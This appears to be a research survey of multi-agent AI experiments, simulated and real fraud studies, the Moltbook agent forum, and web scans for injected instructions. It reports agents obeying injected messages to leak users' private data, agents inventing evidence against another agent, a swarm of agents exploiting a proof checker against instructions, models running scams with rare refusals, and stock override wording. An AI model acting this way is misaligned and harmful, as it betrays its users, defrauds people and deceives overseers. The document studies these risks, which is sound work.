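In one test, the researchers sent an agent a message with instructions to hand over its user's private data and pass the message on. All six agents in the test group did so. The message circulated for more than twelve minutes and used more than 100 model calls, which the agents' users paid for, before the agents reached their activity limits. Huang and colleagues later wrote that such messages had passed through more than 100 agents, but the original report gives the number as six.

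In the earlier formula, q was close to 1 for this small group, but n was 1 because each agent passed the message to only one other. The message could keep circulating but could not multiply. This result does not show whether an agent would also forward the message to ten others, which matters a great deal for a population of millions.

This attack relied on a flaw in individual agents, each of which obeyed a stranger. Testing agents separately could estimate how often they do that. The network exposed more agents to the attack and allowed a loop that no agent could see from its own position.

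The next test depended more on the group. The attacker got one agent to post a false claim that another agent was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few more agents to support it. The post drew many upvotes and 299 comments from 42 agents. Some agents invented evidence, such as an attempt to access private systems. One agent objected that the thread was a witch hunt and received more downvotes than upvotes.

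Bob wrote 108 of the comments. The other 41 agents wrote 191, but the attacker had nudged some of those agents, so fewer than 200 comments came from agents that the attacker had not approached. More than half of the agents on the platform did not take part. It is still striking that agents made up evidence about one another, but Microsoft Research doesn't say how many comments an ordinary post received, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

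In other tests, three fake accounts vouched for one another, and many of the agents they contacted gave away private information. One agent got a stranger's medical schedule and emergency contact from that person's agent and passed them to the attacker. It had put the request in its own words, so nothing in the request pointed back to the attacker.

Resistance to attacks sometimes spread as well. One agent wrote a statement about privacy that became a top post, and other agents later used its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. Microsoft Research does not report how often attacks succeeded before and after the statement, so the size of its effect is unclear.

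*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al.) describes a similar exercise in which 20 researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts, chat and control of a computer. Its eleven cases include agents obeying people who weren't their owners. The researchers chose which cases to describe, so we can't infer from them how common such failures are.

The agents on Microsoft's platform needed to distrust a lone agent with new information, but making agents more suspicious of one another would not help with every task. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four shared favoured the wrong option, but each agent also held some facts that pointed to the right one, so to do well the group had to trust information that came from only one agent. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and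 groups on other models only 17–36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

### A swarm that learned to cheat

Google DeepMind has studied how cheating spreads through a group of agents. In the experiment, which Clark describes in *Import AI 472*, 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematics problems, some of them unsolved. The agents could post on a message board, message one another privately and read every successful solution in a shared library. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that the organisers would detect it.

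In the first 57 minutes, the agents correctly solved 37 problems. Then one agent found a way to make the automatic checker accept a false proof. The trick spread through the library and then through private messages, and 27 minutes later the remaining 34 problems were marked as solved. The false solutions arrived about twice as fast as the real ones, although the problems left were presumably harder.

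Nine percent of the agents used the trick without hesitation, and another 5% held back at first but then used it, so 14% cheated in total. Another 24% refused and protested by filing bug reports, warning the other agents or stopping work. The remaining 62% never found out about it.

Two features of the set-up helped the cheats. A problem disappeared from the list once the checker had accepted a solution, so an honest agent could spend a long time on a proof and lose the credit to one that took a shortcut. Some agents saw others add false proofs to the library without being punished and concluded that the warning was a bluff. The protesters outnumbered the cheats but could not remove a false solution, and nobody was monitoring the complaints channel.

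The episode ended after 27 minutes because the problems ran out, and most agents had never faced the choice, so the percentages don't measure how honest the model is. With ten times as many problems, many of the 62% would have found the trick in the library, and they might have joined either side.

Having many agents can lead to cheating in two ways here. More agents make it more likely that at least one finds a flaw, even if they never communicate. Once one agent has found it, the others can copy the exploit. The spread through the library shows that copying happened, but only a matching run without the library could show how many agents would have cheated anyway. The experiment is also a case study of a single run, so it can't show how often a group like this would go wrong.

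### From a hundred agents to a million

Apart from *Agent Smith*, whose agents did little except talk in pairs, none of these experiments had more than 400 agents, partly because of cost. Running the teams of Opus 5 agents once through 74 of Paliskara and colleagues' scenarios takes about 3.4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process), even though the largest team had only 52 agents.

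Whether a result carries over to millions of agents depends on what causes it. Each buyer prefers first offers independently of the others, so a million buyers running on the same model would probably share the preference until somebody fixed the model or sellers began to exploit it. The pile-on depended on a forum that every agent could read, but millions of agents would be spread over many sites. Results about spread between agents carry over least well, because nobody knows how many others each agent contacts on the open internet.

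Trends within the experiments are not reliable predictors either. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game together. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of the agents' work that made it into the game fell steeply as the groups grew. Newer models got most of their work in even with 80 agents, although extending the earlier trend to 1,000 agents would have predicted chaos. Agents running two of the newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, managed this mainly by avoiding one another's files, which may not be possible when all the agents need the same resource.

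Many of these experiments use copies of a single model, but this may not make them much less realistic. Most of the agent traffic that HUMAN Security sees comes from two companies, so agents on the open internet may not be very diverse either. They do differ in their users, instructions and histories, and Anthropic expects these differences to make them less alike than its test agents were.

Small experiments are least likely to reveal rare behaviour. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would start something harmful, such as a false rumour or a new way to cheat. An experiment with 100 agents would miss it 99% of the time, while a population of a million would contain about 100 such agents. If other agents copy the behaviour, as in the mathematics swarm, one such agent could be enough to spread it. A better experiment would run the same mix of agents on the same platform in groups of 100, 1,000 and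 10,000, and check whether the harm per agent rises with group size.

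## Experiments on fraud

The argument that agents will make fraud cheaper depends on two assumptions: that models will talk to victims on a fraudster's behalf, and that enough victims will still pay. Researchers have tested the first assumption with simulated victims and part of the second with volunteers. Agents that shop are also a new target for fraudsters, and other experiments have measured how often these agents pay.

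### A simulated platform with ten fraudsters

*When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) simulated a social network with 100 ordinary users and ten fraudsters, all of them language models. The researchers instructed the fraudsters to get as many users as possible to transfer money. The fraudsters began with public posts covering 28 types of fraud, such as fake investments and fake charities, then moved to private messages, and finally asked for payment. The researchers tried 16 models as fraudsters and always used Qwen-2.5-32B for the ordinary users.

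More capable models generally defrauded more users. The Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models defrauded 2–4% of users, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 17% and DeepSeek-R1 41%, although Gemini 2.5 Flash was an exception at only 5%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 both succeeded in just over 60% of their private conversations, but DeepSeek-R1 found far more victims because its agents were more active in public and drew attention to one another's posts.

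The models rarely refused. Llama 3.1 405B often chose to do nothing, but among the other models, the highest refusal rate was 0.3%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

When Ren and colleagues stopped the DeepSeek-R1 fraudsters from sharing information and planning in private, the share of users defrauded fell from 41% to 17%. The number of fraudsters and the model stayed the same, so this is fairly direct evidence that a coordinated group does more harm than the same agents working separately. But the evidence comes from only one model, and results varied between runs. For what appears to be the same set-up with DeepSeek-V3, the researchers report 11%, 12% and 15% in different parts of the paper.

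The share of users defrauded did not rise in a larger population. With 100 fraudsters and 1,000 ordinary users, DeepSeek-V3 agents had defrauded 16.5% of users by the end, compared with 18% in the small version, and they took longer to do so. The total number of victims therefore grew roughly in proportion to the population.

The researchers also tested three countermeasures against DeepSeek-V3, which defrauded 15% of users when no countermeasure was in place. Warning labels on posts and chats reduced this to 10%, but the drop could easily be due to chance. An AI monitor that banned accounts for suspicious public activity reduced it to 3%. The monitor caught about three-quarters of the fraudsters and banned no ordinary users. Having every user warn others about scams reduced it to 2%, and having only half of them do so worked nearly as well.

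The test of warning labels gives very weak evidence that the fraudsters adapted to the warnings. Ren and colleagues saw a "dangerous signal" in the rise of the fraudsters' success rate in private chats from 45.8% to 50%, but 45.8% is what 11 successes in 24 conversations would give, and one more success would make it 50%.

The choice of model to play the ordinary users affected the results as much as any countermeasure. When DeepSeek-V3 played both the ordinary users and the fraudsters, the share of users who were defrauded fell to 1%. The percentages therefore can't be used to predict how many human users would be defrauded.

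### What current models will do

All of those models are now old, as are the ones used in an earlier study, *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (Fang, Bowman and Kang, 2024). The agents in that study completed simulated phone scams 36% of the time. For many of the scams, most failures came from errors in transcribing speech, which better software removes.

In a much newer test, *Cheap Date?* (2026), Francis, Bright and Gallacher had agents attempt romance scams in a mock-up of several online services. EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026) reports that 19 models had ten attempts each. The 21 runs that reached a request for a bank transfer all used open models and cost about 20 cents on average. Very small models couldn't complete the whole sequence, and the closed frontier models generally stopped earlier. Nobody tried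 to get around the models' safeguards, and the simulated targets always went along with the scam, so the test measures which models are able and willing to carry it out.

*I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) reports a less reassuring result for closed models. Squire, who works at the security company F-Secure, had ten current models play the seller in a common marketplace scam, in which the buyer pays a delivery fee for a free item that never arrives. The same model played the buyer, with one of four personalities ranging from trusting to guarded. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of 1,200 conversations (61%). The table shows seven of the ten models, with 120 conversations each.

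| Seller's model | Refused or warned the buyer | Buyer paid in advance | Seller agreed to payment on delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 | 104 | 2 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 99 | 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 0 | 90 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 78 | 41 |
| Muse Spark Open | 55 | 58 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 25 | 88 |
| Grok 4.7 | 120 | 0 | 0 |

Opus 5.5 refused just slightly more often than GPT-6.1 Sol Pro, but it usually agreed that the buyer should pay only when the furniture arrived, which defeats the scam. Because refusal rates miss this difference, Squire recommends scoring what happens to the other party's money.

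Closed frontier models had held up well in the romance test, but the OpenAI and Anthropic models in the table still took money in 193 of 360 conversations. One likely reason is that a delivery fee looks like ordinary business. Squire's instructions never called the sale a scam, and Sonnet 5.5 once reasoned that it did intend to deliver. Some of the 61% may therefore come from models that the operator had deceived, though a buyer would lose the money either way. In 133 conversations, however, the seller recognised a possible scam and still took the payment.

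The models that suspected a test were mostly the ones that refused to take part, so the results may overstate their safety. Because the same model played both seller and buyer, it is also impossible to tell whether the seller was persuasive or the buyer was gullible.

A model trained to resist prompt injection by distrusting text meant to change its behaviour may also distrust good advice. When Muse played both roles and the seller stopped to warn the buyer, the buyer sometimes dismissed the warning as an injected instruction. In one case the seller then resumed its pitch and the buyer paid.

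The conversations cost about 1.5 cents each, even counting both sides. By the break-even formula, one $35 payment would cover about 2,300 conversations. The fraudster would still recover the cost of the model even if people paid a thousand times less often than Squire's simulated buyers. Fraudsters also need only one capable model that complies, and several open models do.

### Tests on real people

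Experiments with human participants are smaller and end well before any theft. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, divided 101 participants into four groups and recorded how many clicked a link in a phishing email. Of those sent generic phishing emails, 12% clicked, compared with 54% of those sent emails written by human experts. When a system researched each target and wrote the email automatically, 54% also clicked, or 56% when the system had some human help.

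The experiment had only about 25 people in each group, so it doesn't establish that the automated system and the experts are equally good. Their true rates could differ by more than 25 percentage points in either direction. Both did much better than the generic emails, and that gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Since the human experts achieved it too, the main advantage of automation would be its lower cost.

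Participants in these experiments lose no money by clicking, and they may not behave as they would at home. In an earlier study, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), the emails had a footer about the research. Students who noticed it might have clicked because they thought the link was safe, or ignored the email because they didn't care about the study.

Agents should save fraudsters the most work in long conversations. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) had volunteers from a university community and its networks chat by text with two partners for a week. The volunteers believed both were people, but one was an AI agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI partner persuaded 46% of volunteers and the human partner 18%. Volunteers also reported trusting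 the AI partner more.

Ten people withdrew and only 22 finished, so the percentages correspond to about ten people who complied with the AI and four who complied with the human. With so few people, the difference is significant at the 5% level in an exact paired test only if everyone who complied with the human also complied with the AI. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, who may have been less skilled than a practised fraudster. They also recommended a puzzle game, while the AI recommended a productivity tool, and the two apps may appeal to different people. The difference in trust is better supported (p = 0.007).

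Ethical limits determined much of this design. An ethics board approved the deception on condition that the risk stayed minimal. The researchers screened volunteers for severe distress, kept the conversations platonic, monitored them, and told everyone the truth afterwards. They could not ethically ask for people's savings, so nobody knows how many of the ten would have handed over money.

Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, most of them low-level workers and survivors of trafficking. From late 2024 onwards, they asked 34 of them about AI, and all 34 said they used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. None described an operation that had fully automated the weeks of trust-building. The main obstacle was cost, since trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model.

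Francis and colleagues now estimate that mid-sized open models cut the cost of a romance scam by more than 90% compared with human labour. This estimate and the interview findings could both be true, because the interviews ended in 2025 and concerned commercial models. But the estimate comes from short simulations with cooperative targets, and a real romance scam can take months.

### Agents as victims

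Fraudsters can also deceive people's agents instead of the people themselves. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam websites, including fake shops, investment platforms and rental listings, and gave agents ordinary tasks to do on them. The sites didn't need to inject instructions, as the attackers in AgentDojo did, because the agent did harm by completing the task it was given.

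Six models, including smaller ones such as Claude Haiku 5.5, completed the fraudulent transaction in 11% to 35% of cases. On genuine websites built the same way, they finished 94% to 100% of their tasks. Agents complied with 28% of scams that asked for a payment but only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a digital wallet.

The agents often knew enough to avoid these mistakes. They recognised 97% of the scam sites when the researchers asked them directly whether a site was a scam. In 45% of the cases where an agent fell for the fraud, it had mentioned a specific risk beforehand. Agents most often justified going ahead by pointing to the user's request, and some treated a spending limit as permission to pay unexpected fees.

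A one-sentence reminder that some websites are scams reduced the deception rate in three of the models from about 28% to 4%. It also lowered their completion rate on genuine sites by three percentage points. An operator could easily add such a reminder, and for most users the added protection would outweigh the lower completion rate.

Every site in the test showed a warning sign before the agent paid, and the researchers had to add one to about half of the sites. A fake shop that looks normal until the parcel fails to arrive would give an agent less to notice, so real deception rates could be higher. On the other hand, each agent started on the fraudulent site, while an agent comparing several shops might never have opened it.

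The test has no human comparison. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) provides the nearest one, for "dark patterns", web designs that steer visitors into choices they didn't intend. These worked in about a third of attempts by 200 people and more than 70% of attempts by agents. They also worked better on larger models and on those that reasoned more, whereas in Ren and colleagues' simulation the more capable victims were harder to fool. Dark patterns differ from fake shops, and the agents date from 2025 or earlier, so it is not yet known whether a current agent is easier to defraud than its user.

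Billing tricks are easier to score because the correct payment is known. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 models small sums of real digital currency to buy data from simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. Their company, BlockRun, runs the gateway that connected the agents to the models. Nine of the 12 models fell for at least one trap. Agents paid in 52 of the 108 cases where a seller asked them to pay again for something they had already bought, a trick much like a false invoice.

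The models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine such requests it received, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra each failed only one of the 80 payment tasks and made no payment or budget errors. Each model tried each task only once, so small differences between them mean little.

These sums were tiny, and the strictest buyer did not always spend least. In one task, Sonnet paid $0.001 a second time for the same file and failed. Opus refused to pay again, bought the file from another seller for $0.01, and passed, spending $0.022 in total compared with Sonnet's $0.013. Opus's caution would matter more with a $5,000 invoice. An operator could also use ordinary software to compare each bill with past receipts, a check that doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

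### Accounts, payments and wary people

Fraudsters have to pay for more than the model. Squire's test left out creating a marketplace listing, keeping the account open and moving the money. Scam workers told Gressel and colleagues that a social media or dating profile with identity documents often cost $70 to $100. If a profile costs $80 and the platform removes it after 200 conversations, it adds 40 cents to the cost of each conversation, more than 25 times the cost of the model. A scam that takes $35 per victim would then need one payment in about 84 conversations to break even, instead of one in 2,300. If the platform removed the profile after 20 conversations, the scam would need one payment in nine conversations.

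So the speed of takedowns may matter more to a fraudster than the price of AI. Ren and colleagues tested bans, but the fraudsters in their experiment could not open new accounts. Takedowns of fake shops are slow. Wu, Liu and colleagues cite research in which Google's Safe Browsing flagged fewer than one in five phishing sites, after an average delay of 4.5 days.

None of these simulations followed the money after the victim sent it. A bank may stop a transfer or freeze the account that receives it. Gressel and colleagues mapped an operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, where 87% of the staff found victims and won their trust. The other 13%, about 40 people, handled the final extraction of money, the laundering, the technology and the management. Insiders said senior staff always took over for the final extraction because a mistake there could waste weeks of work. Agents could replace most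 of the 87% but bring in more victims than the other 40 people could handle.

Real people also differ from simulated ones in how wary they are. Three of Squire's four buyer personalities paid at least 87% of the time once the seller cooperated, but the guarded one, who wanted to know who the seller was, paid 21% of the time. Nobody has measured what share of real buyers resemble each personality. Those shares could also change, because people who hear about a scam become harder to fool, while most of the simulated buyers began each conversation with no memory of earlier ones.

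The experiments also leave out the police. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 0.05% of romance-baiting scammers are ever caught, so for now the omission may not change the results much. Raids on scam compounds do disrupt operations that need hundreds of workers in one building, but police would have less to raid if a fraudster replaced those workers with agents.

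## What was seen on Moltbook, a social network for agents

Moltbook is an internet forum for AI agents that Matt Schlicht opened on 28 January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote in topic groups, much as people do on Reddit, and human visitors are meant only to read. Anybody could send an agent, whereas in an experiment the researchers choose which agents take part. Within days, accounts were debating whether they were conscious, promoting a religion called Crustafarianism and publishing manifestos against humanity. Meta bought the site on 10 March, and it is still running.

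### How an agent joined

Most members ran on OpenClaw, a free program by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger that turns a language model into a personal assistant. It usually runs on the user's own computer, takes requests through an ordinary messaging app and gains abilities from add-ons.

Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, described how one of these assistants joined Moltbook. Its user sent it a link to a file of instructions on Moltbook's site. The assistant followed the instructions to register an account, then gave its user a link to claim the account. The user confirmed ownership by posting on X.

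The file also set up a routine in which the agent would return to Moltbook every four hours or more, download the latest instructions and follow them. Willison pointed out that if the site's owner turned hostile or somebody broke into the site, they could give orders to every agent that used the routine. The agents also read posts by strangers, any of which could contain a prompt injection.

Away from the site, an agent could do whatever its user had set it up to do. One operated its user's Android phone, and another negotiated with several car dealers by email and bought a car. Fortune (2026) reports Willison's warning about a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. Some users bought a separate computer for their agent, but this does little to protect their email if the agent can still read it.

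### Counting the members

Moltbook's home page showed 32,912 agents on 30 January and 1.5 million within about two days. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, reports that the site's database contained only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. Wiz also found that the site did not limit how quickly anyone could register accounts, so one person with a short script could have added a million.

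Wiz's conclusion that the site was "largely humans operating fleets of bots" doesn't follow from the ratio of registered agents to owners, because most of the registered agents never posted. In *When Agents Talk* (2026), the AI security company 10a Labs found that about 39,500 accounts posted in the first seventeen days. If the 17,000 owners had run all of these accounts, they would have averaged just over two each.

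Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, followed the site for longer and also counted accounts that only commented. The table compares their counts with the others, including the site's own figures for June.

| Count | Date or period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 31 January | 1.5 million |
| Human owners in the database | 31 January | about 17,000 |
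| Accounts that posted | 28 January to 13 February | about 39,500 |
| Accounts that posted or commented | 27 January to 15 June | 181,585 |
| Accounts with regular activity and at least ten posts or comments | 27 January to 15 June | 30,076 |
| Registered agents | 6 June | 2.9 million |
| Agents with a verified human owner | 6 June | 206,839 |

Only about 6% of registered agents had ever posted or commented by June, and about 1% were regulars. Even the active accounts may not all be separate agents. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* describes a popular post in which an agent admitted registering a second account after forgetting about the first.

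### An open database

At first, Moltbook had no way to tell an agent from a person with a script. In February it added a puzzle that a language model can solve within the time limit but most people can't. A person can still get through by giving the puzzle to a model.

A more serious weakness, which 404 Media reported on 31 January, was that anyone on the internet could read and change the site's database. Wiz found the secret tokens that let the 1.5 million agents post, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some of the conversations contained keys to users' OpenAI accounts. An outsider could have posted as any agent or rewritten any post. Moltbook closed the last of the gaps about three hours after Wiz first contacted it. Another researcher had independently found the same fault, so others may have too.

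People's data did leak, but the cause was a misconfigured database rather than agents acting together. According to Schlicht, AI had written the site's code. The misconfiguration also means that nobody can be sure who wrote any particular post from the site's first four days.

### What the posts contained

10a Labs collected 228,684 posts published between 28 January and 13 February, translated them into English where necessary, and had a language model classify them. The model first separated out the benign posts, then sorted the rest into toxic (harassment and insults), manipulative (emotional pressure, false authority or false urgency) and malicious (scams, password theft or harmful commands). A post that fitted several categories went into the most serious one. The researchers checked about 400 posts by hand and reworded the model's instructions to deal with ambiguous cases.

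The model labelled 18.28% of posts as harmful: 12.88% as manipulative, 3.70% as toxic, 1.48% as malicious and 0.22% without a category. The manipulative label, which accounts for most of the total, is the least reliable. Human checkers disagreed with the model about it most often, and it covered anti-human rhetoric that a user might have requested as a joke. The malicious share is more reliable because a security expert reviewed those posts separately.

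There were 3,378 malicious posts. Some were meant to get passwords and keys from agents, or to make them run commands on their users' computers. Others promoted malicious add-ons or offered agents free access to a model through a stranger's server, which could then read everything they sent. Two accounts wrote the largest group, about 207 posts promoting a trading scam. About 112 posts with links to cryptocurrency scams came from 112 different accounts.

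Harmful posts appeared among ordinary ones in communities about trading, agent design, tools and automation, so a user could not avoid them by limiting an agent to practical topics. An instruction to install something probably looks more normal in a discussion of tools than in one about consciousness.

Two accounts, probably controlled by one person, flooded the site on 31 January. One campaign posted a friendly greeting 1,884 times, 1,018 of them in one minute, along with a prompt injection meant to make agents upvote posts and follow accounts. The other posted a slogan 5,295 times, 4,999 of them in one minute. If the model labelled all of these posts harmful, they made up about a sixth of the harmful total, and the harmful share would have been 15.6% without them, so one person with a script can noticeably change a statistic about tens of thousands of accounts. The floods came before Moltbook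 introduced its puzzle, so they don't show whether the puzzle works.

### Telling agents from their owners

10a Labs points out that a prompt injection is equally dangerous to the agent that reads it whether a person or another agent wrote it. But anyone studying how agents behave needs to know which posts people steered.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to tell from the timing of posts whether agents were acting on their own or being prompted by people. An agent following a routine should post at regular intervals, and occasional prompts from a person should make those intervals uneven. Li measured the unevenness with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 4 hours give a coefficient of about 0.1, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 21 hours give one well above 1.

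Li classified accounts with a value below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and 29.9% fell in between. The other 82% of all accounts had posted too little to classify.

These percentages are less informative than they look, because an agent may visit the site and decide not to post. Suppose an agent visits every four hours and posts with probability p each time, without any human involvement. The coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is then

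√(1 − p)

The agent would have to post on more than three-quarters of its visits to count as autonomous. If it posted on one visit in ten, its coefficient would be 0.95, and a user who switched the computer off at night could push it above 1. Conversely, a person's spam script that runs on a timer would look autonomous. Accounts in the autonomous group posted a median of 11.3 times a day. An agent that visits every four hours and posts once per visit can post at most six times a day, so many of these accounts were not following the standard routine.

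Li had no posts of known origin to test the method on. The main check was to see which accounts posted first after a shutdown of about 44 hours in early February, when every agent needed a new token. Accounts with irregular timing made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours, which Li takes as a sign that people were running those accounts. But Li also writes that agents on a routine resumed first because they needed no help from their users, so the shutdown does little to confirm the method.

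Li also traced the origins of six themes that had attracted attention, including consciousness, Crustafarianism and hostility to humans, and found that none had started with a clearly autonomous account. But Li could classify only four of the six accounts that started them, and autonomous accounts were rare enough that four accounts chosen at random would include none about half the time.

Changes in the themes after the shutdown are somewhat better evidence. Anti-human content fell from 0.43% of posts to 0.06%, which suggests that a few people had kept it going, though the novelty may also have worn off. References to "my human" fell from 17.2% to 4.4%. Moltbook's instruction file had suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with, so this habit came from the file rather than from the agents or their owners.

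Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 agent owners and surveyed 53. Of those surveyed, 50 had changed their agent's set-up, and about two-thirds did so at least weekly. One interviewee broadened his agent's subject from food prices to finance when it became repetitive. Another paid little attention to the content of his agent's posts, as long as they won votes and nobody reported them as spam. The survey covered only agents whose posts were unusually distinctive, and fewer than one in five invited owners took part, so the typical owner may do less. In these cases, the owner set a direction and the agent wrote the posts, so they can't be classified as simply autonomous or human.

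### An agent society or human theatre

Some researchers have accepted the site's description of itself. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes a society of more than two million agents with no human users in the loop. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) still described agents interacting "without human intervention" in June, four months after Wiz and Li published their findings.

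*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard for an agent society. The agents must have their own or their users' objectives, be subject to shared rules, decide for themselves how to act, and interact in large numbers over time. Lee, Bu and colleagues think no existing system meets all four conditions. If the agents have little autonomy, the system may be a society of their operators instead.

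Moltbook had shared rules and many active accounts, but interactions were shallow. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) examined 2.2 million comments from the first 12 days and found that the vast majority replied directly to a post rather than to another comment. Agents also did not appear to form lasting ties. Li found that only about 1% of links between accounts went both ways, compared with 20–30% in human networks. That figure is probably too low, because Li had only 11.6% of the comments and many of the missing ones could have been replies.

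*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments. It found many of the same statistical patterns as in human communities, such as a small number of posts getting most of the attention. These patterns don't show whether the activity came from people, scripts or agents, because all three can produce them.

Moltbook had a lot of spam. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, nearly all of them on 5 February and often within seconds of one another on the same post. These made up about 3% of the 3.86 million comments posted in the site's first two weeks. Li reports them as 32% of all comments, but that figure is their share of an early sample.

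Yet not all the posts came from people pretending to be agents. Lai and colleagues measured how much the meaning of posts varied, on a scale where identical texts score 0 and two unrelated Reddit posts score about 0.89. Posts by the same Reddit user within a week scored 0.79 on average, while posts by the same Moltbook agent scored 0.49. If people had written most of the Moltbook posts themselves, the agents' scores should have been closer to Reddit's. The finding is also relevant to correlated failures, because agents with thousands of different owners wrote alike. But similar writing does not prove that they would make the same mistakes.

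Moltbook was most plausibly a mix of spam and posts from AI assistants partly steered by people. It is therefore poor evidence of what agents would do if left alone. But agents on the open internet will also have users who steer them and spammers who exploit them, so Moltbook may resemble the future internet more closely than a society of agents without people would.

### From exposure to harm

Brach and colleagues found that agents had posted passwords, access keys and the secret phrases that unlock cryptocurrency wallets on public pages. Their software recognised these by pattern, so some may have been fakes or examples. The researchers did not show that anyone had used them.

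The same researchers tested whether training a language model on Moltbook posts would harm it. The model's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 36.6% to as low as 18.7%. An equal number of Reddit posts lowered the score to 21.4% with the same settings, and did slightly more damage than the Moltbook posts with lighter training. This suggests that the drop had little to do with agents having written the posts. The researchers conclude that Moltbook was probably a "harmless slopocalypse", but warn of rarer risks such as leaked passwords. They tested only one fairly small model.

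Studies of Moltbook measured how much hostile text was on the site, but nobody measured which posts each agent read or how likely a malicious post was to hijack it. If 30,000 active agents each read 120 posts a day and 1.48% of those posts are malicious, each agent reads nearly two malicious posts a day. If each malicious post has a 0.1% chance of hijacking the agent that reads it, there would be about 53 hijackings a day across all the agents. If the chance is 0.001%, there would be about one every two days. The 1.48% figure comes from the site's chaotic first weeks, and the share may have changed since. Li cites another early estimate, from the Simula Research Laboratory in Norway, that 2.6% of content contained injections.

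*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that posts with risky instructions were more likely than other posts to draw replies that enforced norms, such as warnings. These warnings could protect agents that read the thread later, much as one agent's statement about privacy seemed to help others on Microsoft's internal platform. But an agent can post a warning and still follow the instructions, or follow them without posting anything. To find out whether agents followed them, researchers would need records from users' computers of what each agent did after reading the post.

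## Hostile instructions and add-ons found on the live web

On the open web, as on Moltbook, hostile texts are easier to count than their effects. Researchers can measure how many hostile texts exist, how many agents read them, and how many of those agents obey, but any of these numbers can be large while the next is tiny. Obeying isn't always harmful, since many of the texts would only make an agent write nonsense. News reports have often treated the number of texts as the number of hijacked agents.

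### How researchers search for injected text

Most searches for hostile instructions start from Common Crawl, a public archive that publishes a snapshot of two to three billion web pages every month. A program scans the pages for typical wording, such as a command to ignore earlier instructions. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang compiled 3,963 such phrases and searched for them in 1.2 billion pages from October 2025, about half of that month's snapshot (*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, 2026).

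The program found 27,860 matches. The researchers reviewed them individually or in groups of similar cases and rejected 57%. Tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection often contain the same phrases. For the remaining matches, the researchers compared the page's code with what a browser displays to see whether a human visitor could have read the text. They then sorted the texts by purpose.

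Google took a similar approach in a scan it published in April 2026, but used its Gemini model to assess whether each suspicious passage fitted the rest of the page before people made the final check.

These searches give minimum figures. They miss unfamiliar wording, text inside images, most social media, and anything a site shows only to agents.

### Eight pages in a million

Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injected text on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million. These pages belonged to 285 of the 24.8 million sites in the sample. An agent that read 100 randomly chosen pages a day would come across one roughly every three and a half years.

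To learn more about the purposes of such texts, the researchers added 2,046 pages from two search engines that index internet-connected machines. The table covers both sets, and its rows overlap because one text can have several purposes.

| Apparent purpose | Injected texts | Pages | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or corrupt its output | 8,894 | 7,311 | 1,864 |
| Restrict the reuse of content or personal data | 4,093 | 3,358 | 1,795 |
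| Expose visitors that are bots | 3,096 | 2,356 | 245 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 1,257 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 | 10 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 1,460 | 121 |

Even if all ten data-theft pages came from the general crawl, they would make up fewer than one page per 100 million. Most of the disruptive texts would make a model produce random or repetitive output, but 157 contained commands, some meant to delete files or databases. Of the promotional texts, 48 were meant to help job applicants with automated screening.

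Site operators wrote 81% of the injected texts in the general crawl, many of them to defend their own sites against crawlers. Visitors' comments and similar contributions accounted for only 220 texts on 127 pages, or about one page in nine million. Comments from strangers that hijack agents on reputable sites therefore seem rare on the pages Common Crawl covers, but it mostly leaves out social media, where comments are most common.

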